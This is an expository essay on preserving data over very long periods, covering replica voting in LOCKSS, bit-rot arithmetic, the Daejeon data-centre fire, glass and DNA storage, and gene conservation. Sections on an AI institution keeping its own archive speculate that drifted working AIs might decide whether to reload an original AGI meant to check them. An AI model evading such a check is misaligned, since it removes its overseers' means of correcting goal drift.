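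Extra copies help much more if the owner checks them, but how much they help depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If faults are detected promptly and the type of disk stays the same, each additional independent copy multiplies the average time to loss by about four million. In the worst case that Baker and colleagues considered, where a fault in one copy makes faults in the others far more likely, each additional copy multiplies that time by only ten. Buying better disks helps less than checking copies or keeping them independent. The high-quality disk cost about 14 times as much per byte as a consumer model and was roughly half as likely to fail within five years.

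The independence of replicas is easy to overestimate. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, a replica across the river took over as planned. But chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and it eventually stopped because it could not keep running unattended.

### Libraries that vote

Stanford University's LOCKSS programme, short for Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe, protects journals mainly by having libraries keep independent copies and check them against each other. Libraries used to own the paper journals they subscribed to, but they usually rent access to the publisher's copy of an online journal. In LOCKSS, each library runs a cheap computer that collects and keeps its own copy. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) presents a stronger way for the computers to compare their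 copies, drawing on a test that had been running at about 50 libraries since 1999.

Each computer regularly polls a random sample of other libraries that hold the same journal. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, a companion paper, gives the typical interval as three months. The computer sends each library a random number, which the library combines with its own copy to compute a kind of checksum. Because the number is new each time, a library that has lost its copy can't answer by repeating an old result.

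If nearly all the votes agree with the computer's own copy, it does nothing until the next poll. If a large majority disagree, for example 80%, it fetches a copy from one of the libraries that disagreed and counts the votes again. Any result in between raises an alarm for a person to investigate. Libraries only send repairs to computers whose copies have matched theirs in the past, so nobody can use the system to get journals they never had.

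LOCKSS treats a close vote as evidence of an attack instead of accepting the majority's version. If an attacker has altered half of all the copies and a computer polls ten libraries at random, the computer will raise an alarm unless at least eight votes agree, which happens only about 11% of the time. An attacker who wants to alter most of the copies gradually must pass through the point where half are altered.

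The design also slows attackers down. A computer must prove that it has done a substantial calculation to take part in a poll, so pretending to be a thousand libraries takes a thousand libraries' worth of computing. Loyal libraries call polls at their own pace, whatever resources the attacker uses. Maniatis and colleagues avoided relying on secret keys that have to last for decades, because keys tend to leak and an archive can't check or repair them as it can documents. They also assumed that libraries would run several independently written versions of the software.

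The designers then simulated attackers with unlimited computing power over decades. Even if a software flaw immediately gave the attacker control of a third of the computers, sustained effort raised the chance of a reader getting a damaged copy by at most a further 3.5%. The simulations covered only the kinds of attack the designers had thought of, so they are weaker evidence than a record of real attacks would be.

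LOCKSS has no master copy. It treats the version that nearly all the libraries hold as correct, which makes sense because each library collected its own copy from the publisher independently. If the publisher altered an article before anyone collected it, the libraries would all preserve the altered version.

### A petabyte for a century

David Rosenthal, one of the designers of LOCKSS, doubts that anyone can know whether an archive is reliable enough. In *Bit Preservation* (Rosenthal, 2010), he considered what it would take to have a 50% chance of keeping a petabyte intact for a century. Suppose that the only danger is bits flipping at random, like the decay of radioactive atoms. The half-life of a bit, the time after which it has a 50% chance of having flipped, must then be about the number of bits multiplied by the number of years:

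8 × 10¹⁵ × 100 = 8 × 10¹⁷ years

That is about 60 million times the age of the universe.

To test whether a system is this good, a buyer could fill a thousand of them with a petabyte each, wait a year and read everything back. If the system only just met the target, Rosenthal would expect about five flipped bits (a more exact calculation gives seven). Chance could easily produce four or ten, so the result would be weak evidence of whether the system met the target. *Keeping Bits Safe* (2010), his companion article, puts the cost of the test at ten times the price of the system.

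Manufacturers base their reliability claims on models. Sun Microsystems advertised a storage system with a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years, but its terms of sale disclaimed any liability for lost data. These models usually assume that failures are independent and the software has no bugs, although field studies contradict both assumptions. Even with a mean that long, three systems in ten could lose data in the first year if others lasted long enough.

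Researchers can measure the much higher error rates of ordinary storage. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote large files to its storage systems and checked them over six months. About one byte in a billion had become permanently corrupt. Rosenthal calculated that this implies a half-life of at most 200 million years, so those systems fell short of his target by a factor of more than a billion.

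In theory, copies and checks can close this gap. At the CERN error rate, two copies that fail independently would have about a 95% chance of keeping the petabyte intact for a century, if the owner compares them every month and uses checksums to tell which one is right. Rosenthal agrees that copying and checking help, but objects that the software that does them also has bugs, and that no affordable test could show that the whole system works. Replacing the hardware every five years doesn't make the target easier to meet, because the data are still at risk for the full century and each move can introduce mistakes.

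No affordable test could confirm Finnveden's billion-year calculation, so if one of its assumptions is wrong, the first evidence may be the loss of the data.

### The fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery exploded in a fifth-floor server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs many of the South Korean government's computer systems. The fire burned for about 22 hours and, by the first official count, suspended 647 public services (Sakshi Post, *South Korea: 62 online public services restored*). It destroyed 96 systems (Sakshi Post, *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea*).

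According to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, 95 of those 96 systems had backups. The exception was G-Drive, where officials kept their working documents. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reported that G-Drive held 858 terabytes, which the government judged would be difficult to recover. The newspaper's later article, *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, reported that about 191,000 officials in 74 agencies had lost all the files they stored there.

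Accounts differ on why there was no usable backup. The Asia Business Daily reported that G-Drive's large capacity and low performance had made an external backup impossible. ZDNet Korea's *3000억 DR 시장 열린다* (2026) reported that the servers and backup equipment were in the same space and that copying to a remote site had not worked properly. G-Drive was nearly as large as Rosenthal's petabyte, but its error rate played no part in the loss.

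The batteries had passed routine tests that year and the year before, but they were past their ten-year lifespan, and the centre had been advised to replace them. State auditors later traced the fire to the work on the batteries (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026). The contractor had passed the job to another company, which passed it to two unlicensed firms that did not turn off the power to the battery rack. The centre never checked their licences. Five months earlier, the National Fire Agency had decided to inspect the building, but an official turned the inspectors away because the server rooms were a security zone. During the fire, the centre asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment. The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, about six times the centre's own estimate, and services took 95 days to return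 to normal.

A year later, the government announced that another centre would copy 121 of the Daejeon systems in real time by the first half of 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. Real-time copying would protect the data from another fire, but it would also copy an accidental deletion almost immediately, so the archive would still need older copies that the deletion couldn't reach.

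### Mistakes, money and old formats

Rosenthal cites an estimate that operator error caused three-quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years. An administrator who can change every copy can destroy them all by mistake. Baker and colleagues praised the British Library for arranging its archive so that no administrator could affect more than one copy. They preferred this to requiring two people to approve each dangerous action, because in a crisis both may make the same wrong assumption.

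Few such figures exist, partly because organisations hide their failures. Baker and colleagues wrote that the typical response to data loss "is to cover it up", and they proposed an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. The published record therefore probably understates losses from human error, whereas disk errors appear in automatic logs.

Archives also run out of money, and a digital archive can't survive long without upkeep. In 2008 the San Diego centre spent about $1.05 million a year to keep one online copy of a petabyte. If costs fall by 30% a year, keeping a copy for ever costs about 3.3 times the first year's bill. Some organisations can afford that, but each extra copy makes it more likely that the money will run out, which limits how much safety an archive can gain from redundancy.

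Even if the digits survive, people may lose the ability to read them. Camera makers have stored raw photographs in their own undocumented formats, which may become unreadable once a company stops supporting them. Twelve-inch video laser discs may still hold their data, but working players are hard to find. An archive that loses the key to its encrypted files loses the files too, however many copies it has. Baker and colleagues describe a large company that closed a research laboratory and sent its projects on tape to another laboratory. By the time researchers wanted the data, nobody knew what was on which tape, and there was too much to index again.

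Archivists can convert files to a new format before the old one becomes unreadable. But conversion changes the bits, so comparing checksums before and after can't show whether the content survived. Someone has to decide what counts as the same content and test for that.

### An AI that kept its own archive

This experience covers only a few decades, and much of it concerns data that nobody was willing to spend much on. An AI institution that wanted to preserve its goals would have several advantages. It would not lose interest in its archive or forget what was on the tapes. It could check its copies constantly, and it could preserve the software needed to read them by continuing to use it.

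The institution would also have less to store. In Rosenthal's calculation, the required half-life depends on the number of bits times the number of years, so keeping one terabyte for a million years requires a half-life only ten times as long as keeping a petabyte for a century. If the AI's weights fitted in a terabyte, each online copy would have cost about $1,000 a year at San Diego's 2008 prices, so the institution could afford many copies.

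But the AI would still need to replace its hardware. If each machine lasted five years, a million years would take about 200,000 generations of machines. If each replacement had a one in a million chance of introducing a mistake that spoiled every copy, the chance of losing the record in that time would be about 18%. Running the old software unchanged on new machines would avoid format conversions, but the AI might eventually have reason to convert itself into something faster, and it could not use a checksum to verify that its goals had survived.

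The institution would also find it harder than the libraries did to keep its copies independent. LOCKSS libraries have different owners, staff and budgets, and each collected its copy separately. In the proposals for lock-in, one power controls every site, and all the copies are maintained by AIs with the same weights, and so probably the same weaknesses. That is close to having a single administrator with access to everything. The institution could give some copies to outsiders with different systems, but then it would have to trust them. Founders who want the institution to resist outside interference would have a strong reason to keep outsiders away from its archive, just as the official in Daejeon kept fire inspectors out of the server rooms.

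## Storage media designed to last without upkeep

Some engineers have tried to avoid the constant upkeep of a working archive by writing records into a material that hardly decays, sealing it and leaving it alone. Richard Black, who led Microsoft's research on storing data in glass, says that film studios, music archives and similar organisations need media that can survive "benign neglect" (Dumé, 2026, *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years*).

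A sealed record is safe from careless operators and from mistakes in moving data to new machines. But nobody repairs it, so when someone reads it, the error-correcting code must correct all the accumulated damage at once. The material therefore has to decay extremely slowly, and engineers need a way to estimate the decay rate without waiting thousands of years.

### Estimating a lifetime with a furnace

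Heat speeds up most kinds of decay. In accelerated ageing, engineers heat samples to several high temperatures, measure how fast each one decays, and calculate from the pattern how slowly the material would decay in storage. The calculation usually relies on the Arrhenius law:

k = A·exp(−E/RT)

Here k is the rate of decay, T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and R is a physical constant. The activation energy E is the energy that atoms need before they can move into a new arrangement, and A is roughly how often they get the chance. Comparing two temperatures makes A cancel out:

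lifetime in storage ÷ lifetime in the test = exp[(E/R)(1/T_storage − 1/T_test)]

The estimate therefore depends on E, which sits in an exponent.

Researchers at Microsoft's Project Silica fired extremely short laser pulses into glass, each of which slightly changed the glass at one point, and read the marks back with a microscope. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* (Allison, Anderson and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) claimed a lifetime of more than 10,000 years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's Project Silica write-once storage could store terabytes of data*, the researchers held marked samples at 440, 460, 480 and 500 °C, tracked how quickly the marks faded, and calculated an activation energy of 3.28 electronvolts for the fading.

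With that value, the marks fade about 63 times faster at 500 °C than at 440 °C. If the same curve holds at lower temperatures, one hour at 500 °C does as much damage as about 10,700 years at 290 °C or about 10³¹ years at 20 °C.

If the true E were 10% lower than the estimate, the marks would fade 42 times faster at the higher temperature, not the measured 63. The 10,700 years at 290 °C would then fall to about 1,700, and the estimate for 20 °C would fall by a factor of about 3,000. If E were 10% higher, the estimate for 20 °C would rise by the same factor, so an uncertainty of 10% either way gives a range that spans a factor of about ten million.

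Even the lowest of these figures for room temperature is extremely long, so the error in E matters less than the fact that the calculation covers only the kind of decay that is visible in the furnace. A second, hypothetical kind with an activation energy of half an electronvolt could take a thousand hours to ruin the marks at 500 °C, so it would go unnoticed in a test where the marks fade within an hour. But it would slow down much less as the glass cools, and at 20 °C it would destroy the record in about 25,000 years.

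Allison and colleagues tested only heat, so their estimate does not account for mechanical stress or chemical corrosion, as Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) notes. Water slowly corrodes glass, so people who plan to bury nuclear waste in borosilicate glass study the process in real time. ZHAW's *When Glass Ages* (2025) describes an experiment that followed a simplified version of that glass in water for up to 27 years. A thin gel formed on the surface and slowed further damage as it matured. The gel helped in that case, but it shows that the rate of corrosion can change over time, so early measurements may not predict later damage.

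Old objects allow a longer test of durability. *Shipwreck glass reveals insights into waste-form durability* compared glass ingots from an eighteenth-century shipwreck with glass weathered in the laboratory. The comparison covers less than 300 years, under 3% of the lifetime Microsoft claims.

### Data in glass

Project Silica's densest plate is made of pure fused silica, measures 12 centimetres square by 2 millimetres thick, and stores 4.8 terabytes in 301 layers. The ageing tests used borosilicate, the cheaper glass of oven doors. A borosilicate plate holds about 2 terabytes, and the laser makes a different kind of mark in it. The longest real test of stored data lasted only several months. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers wrote the same data to three plates and recovered all of it in 37 readings over that time.

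The University of Southampton, where Microsoft's method has its roots, has claimed far longer lifetimes. SPIE's *Eternal 5D data storage via ultrafast-laser writing in glass*, the Southampton team's own account, gives a lifetime of 3 × 10²⁰ years at 30 °C, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and 13.8 billion years at 189 °C, about the age of the universe. The marks in this glass are tiny gratings with gaps between them, and the data disappear when the gaps collapse. The team measured the collapse in heated samples and extrapolated the lifetimes from those measurements. Guinness World Records' *Most durable digital storage medium* presents the extrapolation as fact, stating that the material is stable at room temperature for 300 quintillion years.

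Claims about capacity have also run ahead of what has been demonstrated. The University has advertised up to 360 terabytes per disc, but the early demonstration stored a 300-kilobyte text file, according to Laser Focus World's *5D crystal could enable hundreds-of-terabytes data storage with unlimited lifetime*. In a 2018 presentation, Kazansky, who leads the group, listed the 360 terabytes next to a current capacity of 2 terabytes. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *100-Layer Error-Free 5D Optical Data Storage by Ultrafast Laser Nanostructuring in Glass*, wrote *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* in 100 layers, at a density that would put 350 gigabytes on a disc. At first they read only about 80% of the data correctly, because the surrounding layers blurred the image. After software removed the blur, the three layers they report checking had no errors. They also used a new kind of mark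 made of scattered pores, but the well-known lifetime estimate is based on heating the older gratings.

A laser writes data to a glass plate once, and the machine that reads the plate can't alter it, a property Finnveden and colleagues would value. David Rosenthal points out in *Microsoft's Project Silica* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) that malware therefore cannot encrypt or erase the data. But he predicts that the technology will fail commercially, because the market for archival storage is too small to bring down the price of the lasers. Black says in *Project Silica* (2026) that Microsoft finished its research in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a product.

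### Tungsten and DNA

In *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (2013), de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues set out to make a record that would outlast humanity and survive for between a million and a billion years. They sealed patterns of tungsten, a metal that melts above 3,400 °C, in silicon nitride, a tough ceramic.

They began by calculating how hard a bit must be to disturb. If atoms attempt to escape their arrangement *f* times a second, and the code can correct a fraction α of wrong bits, then data will last for a time *t* when

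E > *k*T × ln(*tf*/α)

where *k*T is the typical energy of heat at the storage temperature. With a billion attempts a second and one error in 100,000, a million years needs a barrier of 63 *k*T, and a billion years needs 70. Making the barrier 11% higher thus makes the data last a thousand times longer. The same logarithm that makes long-lived media fairly easy to design also makes their lifetimes very hard to pin down.

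By this theory, data that survives an hour at 188 °C undamaged would last a million years at room temperature. De Vries and colleagues heated a sample patterned with fine parallel lines, which simulated dense data, to 200 °C for an hour and saw no change under an electron microscope. Another sample survived an hour at 575 °C, from which the theory predicts a lifetime of 9 × 10²⁹ years, a figure they called "highly unlikely". Their theory assumes that a bit fails in one jump, but in a real material it might fail through several easier steps. They also thought that erosion, fracture and vandalism might matter more than any failure that heating could reveal.

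In the oven, the ceramic peeled at 650 °C, probably because its layers and the metal expanded at different rates, and whiskers rich in tungsten and oxygen grew from the surface. After four hours at 1,100 °C, which a house fire can reach in places, nothing recognisable remained. On samples that stored data as QR codes (square barcodes that a phone can read), heating to 240–440 °C cracked the covering layer. The cracks changed the colours in the image, and the software could no longer read some of the codes, although the tungsten underneath was intact.

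DNA can also serve as a storage medium, since chemists can build strands with any sequence of its four letters. Robert Grass and colleagues (2015) wrote 83 kilobytes of text, consisting of Switzerland's Federal Charter and a work by Archimedes, into 4,991 strands of 158 letters each and sealed them in silica. Loose strands have no order, so each one carried an index showing where it belonged, according to ChemistryViews' *Long-Term Storage of Digital Information in DNA*, and extra letters for error correction.

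The code belongs to the Reed–Solomon family. Grass illustrates it with a parabola in the World Economic Forum's *Could we preserve our data in DNA?* (2015). Three points are enough to define the curve, but the researchers store five, so a reader who loses any two can still redraw it. If one point has moved, the other four still lie on the same parabola, so the reader can identify the wrong point and discard it.

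Grass and colleagues kept the sealed DNA at 70 °C for a week and then recovered both texts without error. Few of the other tests heated real data and then decoded it. By the team's calculation, a week at 70 °C equals 2,000 years at 9.4 °C, about the average temperature of central Europe, or 2 million years at −18 °C. These figures imply an activation energy of about 1.6 electronvolts. If the true value were 10% lower, the 2 million years would fall to about 300,000.

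### What bones, ice and clay have kept

Morten Allentoft and colleagues (2012) measured how much DNA remained in the dated bones of moa, extinct birds of New Zealand, to calculate its half-life, the time in which half of the strands break. A strand can break at any point, so longer strands break sooner. According to *DNA storage*, a review that draws on their work, a strand of 500 letters has a half-life of 30 years at 25 °C, while a strand of 30 letters has a half-life of 500 years. At −5 °C, the predicted half-life of the 30-letter strand is 158,000 years.

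These figures imply a half-life of roughly 1,600 years for a strand of 158 letters in bone at 9.4 °C. The laboratory's estimate of 2,000 years for DNA in silica is believable because bones have preserved DNA on a similar scale without human help. No equivalent check exists for the 3 × 10²⁰ years estimated for the Southampton glass.

How long DNA lasts depends as much on its surroundings as on the molecule itself. *Ancient DNA preservation in the Caribbean* estimates that DNA in human remains there decays about 14 times faster than in Greenland and Alaska, and that little will be recoverable from bones older than about 5,000 years. DNA can also decay quickly in indoor collections. *Temporal patterns of damage and decay kinetics of DNA* reports that DNA in dried museum plants decays about six times faster than in ancient bone, and *Patterns of aDNA damage through time and environments* gives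 a still higher rate for pinned insects, about 17 times that of moa bone.

The oldest DNA comes from very cold places. In 2022 a team of geneticists and geologists reported fragments about two million years old from sediment in northern Greenland. At the decay rate predicted for −5 °C, about one 30-letter fragment in 6,500 would still be whole after that time, so finding some was plausible. The researchers did not recover a readable record of any animal, only scraps that they identified by matching them to the DNA of living or more recently extinct relatives. The genomes of those relatives exist because organisms kept copying their DNA, which preserved more than any single molecule could have by lasting.

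Clay tablets are the best evidence that writing can last without upkeep. Mesopotamian scribes began pressing signs into clay more than 5,000 years ago, and museums hold several hundred thousand of their tablets. Fires that destroyed buildings sometimes baked the tablets inside and made them harder. No one knows how many tablets the scribes made, so the surviving ones are weak evidence of any one tablet's chance of lasting.

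A rough calculation shows why the number of copies matters so much when nobody replaces lost ones. If each sealed copy has a one in a thousand chance per year of being lost to theft, construction, flood or anything else, about one copy in 22,000 remains after 10,000 years. An even chance that at least one survives that long requires about 15,000 copies at the start, and for 20,000 years it requires more than 300 million. A sealed record can therefore last for geological time only if its hiding place is far safer than this, and furnace tests of the medium cannot measure that safety.

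### Who will be able to read it

Clay tablets also show that a record can outlast the knowledge of how to read it. For more than 1,500 years, nobody could read cuneiform, the main script of Mesopotamia. Scholars deciphered it in the nineteenth century using inscriptions that gave the same text in several languages, one of which they could work out. Nobody has yet deciphered Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, although its signs are clear enough to copy exactly. Scholars were able to decipher a related script, Linear B, in 1952 because its language turned out to be an early form of Greek.

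The Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking, designed its Rosetta Disk to last without upkeep. De Vries and colleagues describe it as a nickel disk holding 13,000 pages on more than 1,500 languages. The pages are tiny images, so reading them takes a microscope but no computer, and a reader who knows any one of the languages could use it to help understand the others. The disk's surface scratches easily, so it needs a protective case.

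Denser media are much harder for a finder to read. Tom's Hardware explains that reading a Silica plate takes a machine that photographs each layer through a special microscope, a neural network that estimates which value each mark represents, and an error-correcting code that rebuilds the data. A finder without the network and the code would see only rows of faint dots. De Vries and colleagues decided not to store a reader with their disk because the reader would have to last as long as the disk. They suggested instead putting plans for a reader on the disk, with some of the data large enough to see by eye or through an ordinary microscope. This could solve the problem if the finder understood the visible part.

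The Southampton team faced this problem when they wrote the human genome on a glass disc, now stored in a salt cave in Hallstatt, Austria. The University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024) says that they considered a finder who might be another species or a machine, sharing no frame of reference with us. They engraved a visual key showing four chemical elements, the four bases of DNA, the double helix and a chromosome. A finder who understood the key would still have to discover that the disc contains dots and work out how their orientation and strength stand for letters.

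A careful attempt to write for unknown readers was made for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the United States buries radioactive waste from making weapons. Officials wanted markers that would discourage people from digging there for 10,000 years, about twice as long as writing has existed. In a study published by Sandia National Laboratories in 1993, two teams that included linguists, anthropologists, astronomers and materials scientists proposed designs. The designs repeated the warning in different forms, combining huge earthworks, pictures and written messages that ranged from simple to detailed. The site's plans call for text in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Navajo, with blank space for later people to add translations.

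That blank space brings back the need for upkeep. The stone may need no attention, but the warning stays readable longest if people who still understand it add a translation in every age. Even a warning that readers understand can fail. Some Egyptian tombs carried curses against intruders, and robbers broke in anyway. The designers in New Mexico also had a much easier message to convey than an AI's founders would. "Danger, do not dig" is a single instruction about one place, whereas a goal has to guide choices in situations nobody foresaw.

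### A sealed copy of an AI

If a model's weights took up one terabyte, they would easily fit on a single borosilicate plate. On their own, they would be a long list of numbers. To turn them into an AI, a finder would need to know how the numbers encode values and what calculations to perform with them in what order, and would then need to build hardware that could run those calculations. The founders could also write all this on the plate, in stages, as on the Rosetta Disk. A capable finder could perhaps rebuild the system, but the AI could not pursue any goal until then.

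The proposals for lock-in assume that some institution keeps running, so the ability to read the plate need not be lost. A sealed copy could serve as the unaltered original in MacAskill's scheme, in which the institution periodically reloads the first AGI to check its successors. A glass plate could not pick up later changes, unlike copies that software keeps rewriting to refresh them. But someone has to fetch the plate, run the AGI stored on it and accept its judgment. If the working AIs' goals had drifted, those AIs might be the ones deciding whether to do this.

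## Genes shared by almost all life

Pea plants and cows carry nearly the same instructions for a protein called histone H4. Both inherited them from a single-celled ancestor that lived more than a billion years ago. No DNA molecule lasts that long, and even in frozen ground, DNA breaks into short fragments within a few million years. The instructions survived because cells kept copying them, much as a computer refreshes its memory before the data fade.

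Each round of copying can introduce errors, which later rounds repeat. A sealed glass plate avoids this problem because it isn't copied. Living things limit the damage by copying DNA very accurately, which protects all of it equally. Organisms with harmful errors also leave fewer descendants, but this protects only the parts of the DNA that matter to the organism.

### How accurately cells copy DNA

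DNA consists of two strands of the chemical letters A, C, G and T. A on one strand pairs with T on the other, and C pairs with G, so each strand determines its partner. Before a cell divides, it separates the strands, and enzymes called DNA polymerases build a new partner for each.

Matching letters stick together more strongly than mismatched ones, but the difference in energy is small and on its own would allow about one error in every 100 letters, according to *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing*. Polymerases make far fewer errors because all the correct pairs have nearly the same shape and fit into a pocket in the enzyme. Wrong pairs fit badly, which slows the reaction. *Fidelity of DNA replication* (Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk, 2018) gives an error rate of one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 for this step.

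Most polymerases that copy whole genomes can also proofread. After a polymerase adds a wrong letter, the end of the new strand tends to peel away and move to another part of the enzyme, three or four nanometres away, which cuts off the last letter. The strand then moves back and copying resumes.

In mismatch repair, other proteins scan the DNA for remaining mismatches after the polymerase has moved on. They remove a stretch of the new strand around each one, and the cell fills the gap.

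| Stage | Errors per letter copied |
|---|---|
| Pairing energy alone | 1 in 100 |
| Polymerase's choice of letter | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| After proofreading | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million |
| After mismatch repair | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 billion |

Herr, Ogawa and colleagues (2011) disabled the last two stages in living yeast cells to measure their effect (*Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast*). The yeast mutated 163 times as fast on average without proofreading by one of the main polymerases, and 157 times as fast without mismatch repair. Each stage therefore catches more than 99% of the errors that reach it, and together they cut errors more than 10,000-fold.

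A mismatch between two paired letters in DNA shows that one of them is wrong but not which one, just as two differing copies of a file don't show which is correct if there is no checksum. *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, solves this problem by attaching a chemical tag to its DNA wherever the letters GATC occur. It adds the tags a little after copying, so for a short time the untagged strand must be the new one, and the cell can tell which letter to correct (*The Symmetrical Wave Pattern of Base-Pair Substitution Rates across the Escherichia coli*).

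Repair can come too late because the signal that distinguishes the two DNA strands fades quickly. Enrico Bena, Ollion and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time monitoring of replication errors’ fate reveals the origin and dynamics*, used a microscope to follow more than 20,000 copying errors in live bacteria. Many of the resulting mutations came from errors that the repair proteins had found but not fixed.

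*E. coli* makes about one copying mistake in its 4.6-million-letter genome every 1,000 generations, or about two errors per 10 billion letters copied. Keeping five copies of a file and correcting them by a daily majority vote gives a far lower error rate, but the bacterium has only two strands of DNA and no outside help.

Some mutations would occur even if cells copied undamaged DNA perfectly, because chemicals and radiation damage DNA between divisions, and cells sometimes patch the damage with a less accurate polymerase that can't proofread. *Stability across the Whole Nuclear Genome*, a review of 90 studies of mutation, reports that this polymerase accounts for 40–85% of the mutations in one yeast gene that researchers often use for testing.

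In humans, about 1.29 DNA letters in every 100 million change per generation, or roughly 70 new mutations in each child (*Is there still evolution in the human population?*). These mutations build up over the many cell divisions between a fertilised egg and the eggs or sperm of the next generation. The yearly rate is 4.27 × 10⁻¹⁰ changes per letter. At that rate, about a third of all letters would change at least once in a billion years, so accurate copying alone can't explain why peas and cows have nearly the same H4.

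### Why peas and cows have nearly the same protein

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, of which there are 20 main kinds. Three letters of DNA specify each amino acid in the chain. Plants, animals and fungi wind their DNA around spools made of four kinds of protein, one of which is H4.

Histone H4 has 102 amino acids in both peas and cows, and 100 of them are identical, according to an exercise in a Pearson textbook. Fambrough (1968) proposed that pea and calf histones share an ancestor and do the same job, partly because 27 of the 32 fragments he obtained from H4 were common to both. His group published the complete pea sequence a year later, and it appears in BIOPEP-UWM's *Histone H4, garden pea (Pisum sativum)*. The pea has isoleucine at position 60, where the cow has valine, and arginine at position 77, where the cow has lysine. The amino acids in each pair are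 chemically similar.

To see how surprising this is, compare it with neutral DNA, whose changes don't affect the organism. *Transposable elements contribute to cell and species-specific chromatin looping and gene regulation*, a study of mammals, uses a long-term rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ changes per letter per year. Estimates of when the ancestors of plants and animals separated vary, but suppose it was 1.5 billion years ago. Both lineages have been changing since then, which gives 3 billion years of change in total:

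2.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 3 × 10⁹ = 6.6 changes per letter

After that many changes, a neutral stretch of pea DNA would match its cow counterpart at about 25% of letters, no more than two random sequences would. Two unrelated proteins with H4's mixture of amino acids would agree at about nine of the 102 positions.

The rate is uncertain, and a rate from mammals may not apply to plants and microbes. With the much lower human rate and the same date, each letter would have changed 1.3 times on average, and about 39% of letters would match, still far too few to explain 100 matches out of 102.

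Histone H4 has changed little because of purifying selection, in which harmful mutations disappear from a population as their carriers leave fewer descendants. Much of H4 touches either DNA or the other proteins in the spool that DNA winds around, so most changes make it work worse. Mutations occurred in its gene as often as elsewhere, but the lineages that carried them mostly died out.

The code for H4 is 306 letters of DNA long. At 6.6 changes per letter, it would have changed about 2,000 times without selection. About three-quarters of random changes in a gene alter the protein, so about 1,500 of these would have altered H4. Only two alterations are visible now. Some others may have spread and later been lost, but by this rough estimate, selection must have blocked well over 99% of the possible alterations.

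Selection has preserved the H4 protein much better than the DNA letters that encode it. Most amino acids have several three-letter spellings, so about 4 × 10⁵⁵ different DNA sequences would produce exactly the pea's H4. Changing one spelling to another usually makes little difference to the organism, so selection mostly doesn't remove such changes. Apart from some unusual stretches that have stayed identical letter for letter, DNA tends to be preserved only to the extent that its effects matter to the organism.

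### Harmful changes that spread by luck

Purifying selection is imperfect because chance also affects which genes spread. In a population of N animals with two copies of each gene, there are 2N copies. If each one mutates with probability μ per generation, 2Nμ new mutations arise. A harmless mutation may still take over the whole population by luck, a process that biologists call genetic drift, and its chance of doing so is one in 2N. The population therefore acquires harmless changes at a rate of

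2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

which doesn't depend on its size. That is why long-term change in neutral DNA is a measure of the mutation rate.

A harmful mutation is less likely than a harmless one to take over a whole population. If carriers of one copy leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring, its chance of taking over, relative to a harmless mutation's, is about S/(e^S − 1), where S = 4N*s* and N is the population size. When *s* is 0.001, S is 40 in a population of 10,000, and the mutation almost never takes over. In a population of 100, S is 0.4, and it takes over about 81% as often as a harmless one. Small populations therefore accumulate slightly harmful mutations that selection removes from large ones.

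*Inferring clocks when lacking rocks* (Kuo and Ochman, 2009) compared 42 pairs of related bacterial genomes. In free-living bacteria, DNA letters that can change without altering a protein had changed about 25 times as fast as letters whose changes alter it. The ratio was about 10 in bacteria that can live only with a host and so have smaller populations. The gene for a given protein is therefore better preserved in some organisms than in others, even if they copy their DNA equally well.

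The effect of a change also varies between proteins that work together. H3 and H4 have diverged about a tenth as much as H2A and H2B, the other two proteins in the same spool (*Phylogenetic analysis of the core histones H2A, H2B, H3, and H4*).

### Ribosomes and the genetic code

Peas and cows belong to the branch of life whose cells have a nucleus. All cells share some machinery, including the ribosome, which builds proteins. The ribosome is made of proteins and long strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that uses the letter U in place of T. Carl Woese and colleagues compared RNA from the smaller part of the ribosome across many organisms and found that life divides into three groups: bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms that look like bacteria) and organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

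The sequence is still similar enough to compare across all life, but it has changed. Kuo and Ochman estimated how fast it changes using bacteria that live inside insects and pass from mother to offspring, because insect fossils date the splits between the bacteria. The sequences diverged by 0.025% to 0.091% per million years. At 0.06%, the average for the bacteria in aphids, two lineages would differ at about 6% of positions after 100 million years. Some positions have hardly changed since the three groups separated, while others vary freely. The folded shape has changed less than the sequence, a pattern that Penev, Alvarez-Carreño and colleagues (2021) note in *TwinCons* for such molecules in general.

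Ribosomes have also gained or lost parts. Hartman and Smith (2014), in *The Evolution of the Ribosome and the Genetic Code*, count 57 ribosomal proteins in bacteria, 68 in archaea and 78 in organisms with a nucleus. Only 34 are common to all three groups.

Across whole genomes, species have much less in common. Kuo and Ochman found 37 genes that occurred exactly once in every genome they sampled, whereas *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes. Their sample included bacteria that had lost most of their genes after moving into hosts, so a sample without them would give a longer list. Even so, most genes are preserved far less well than H4 and the ribosome.

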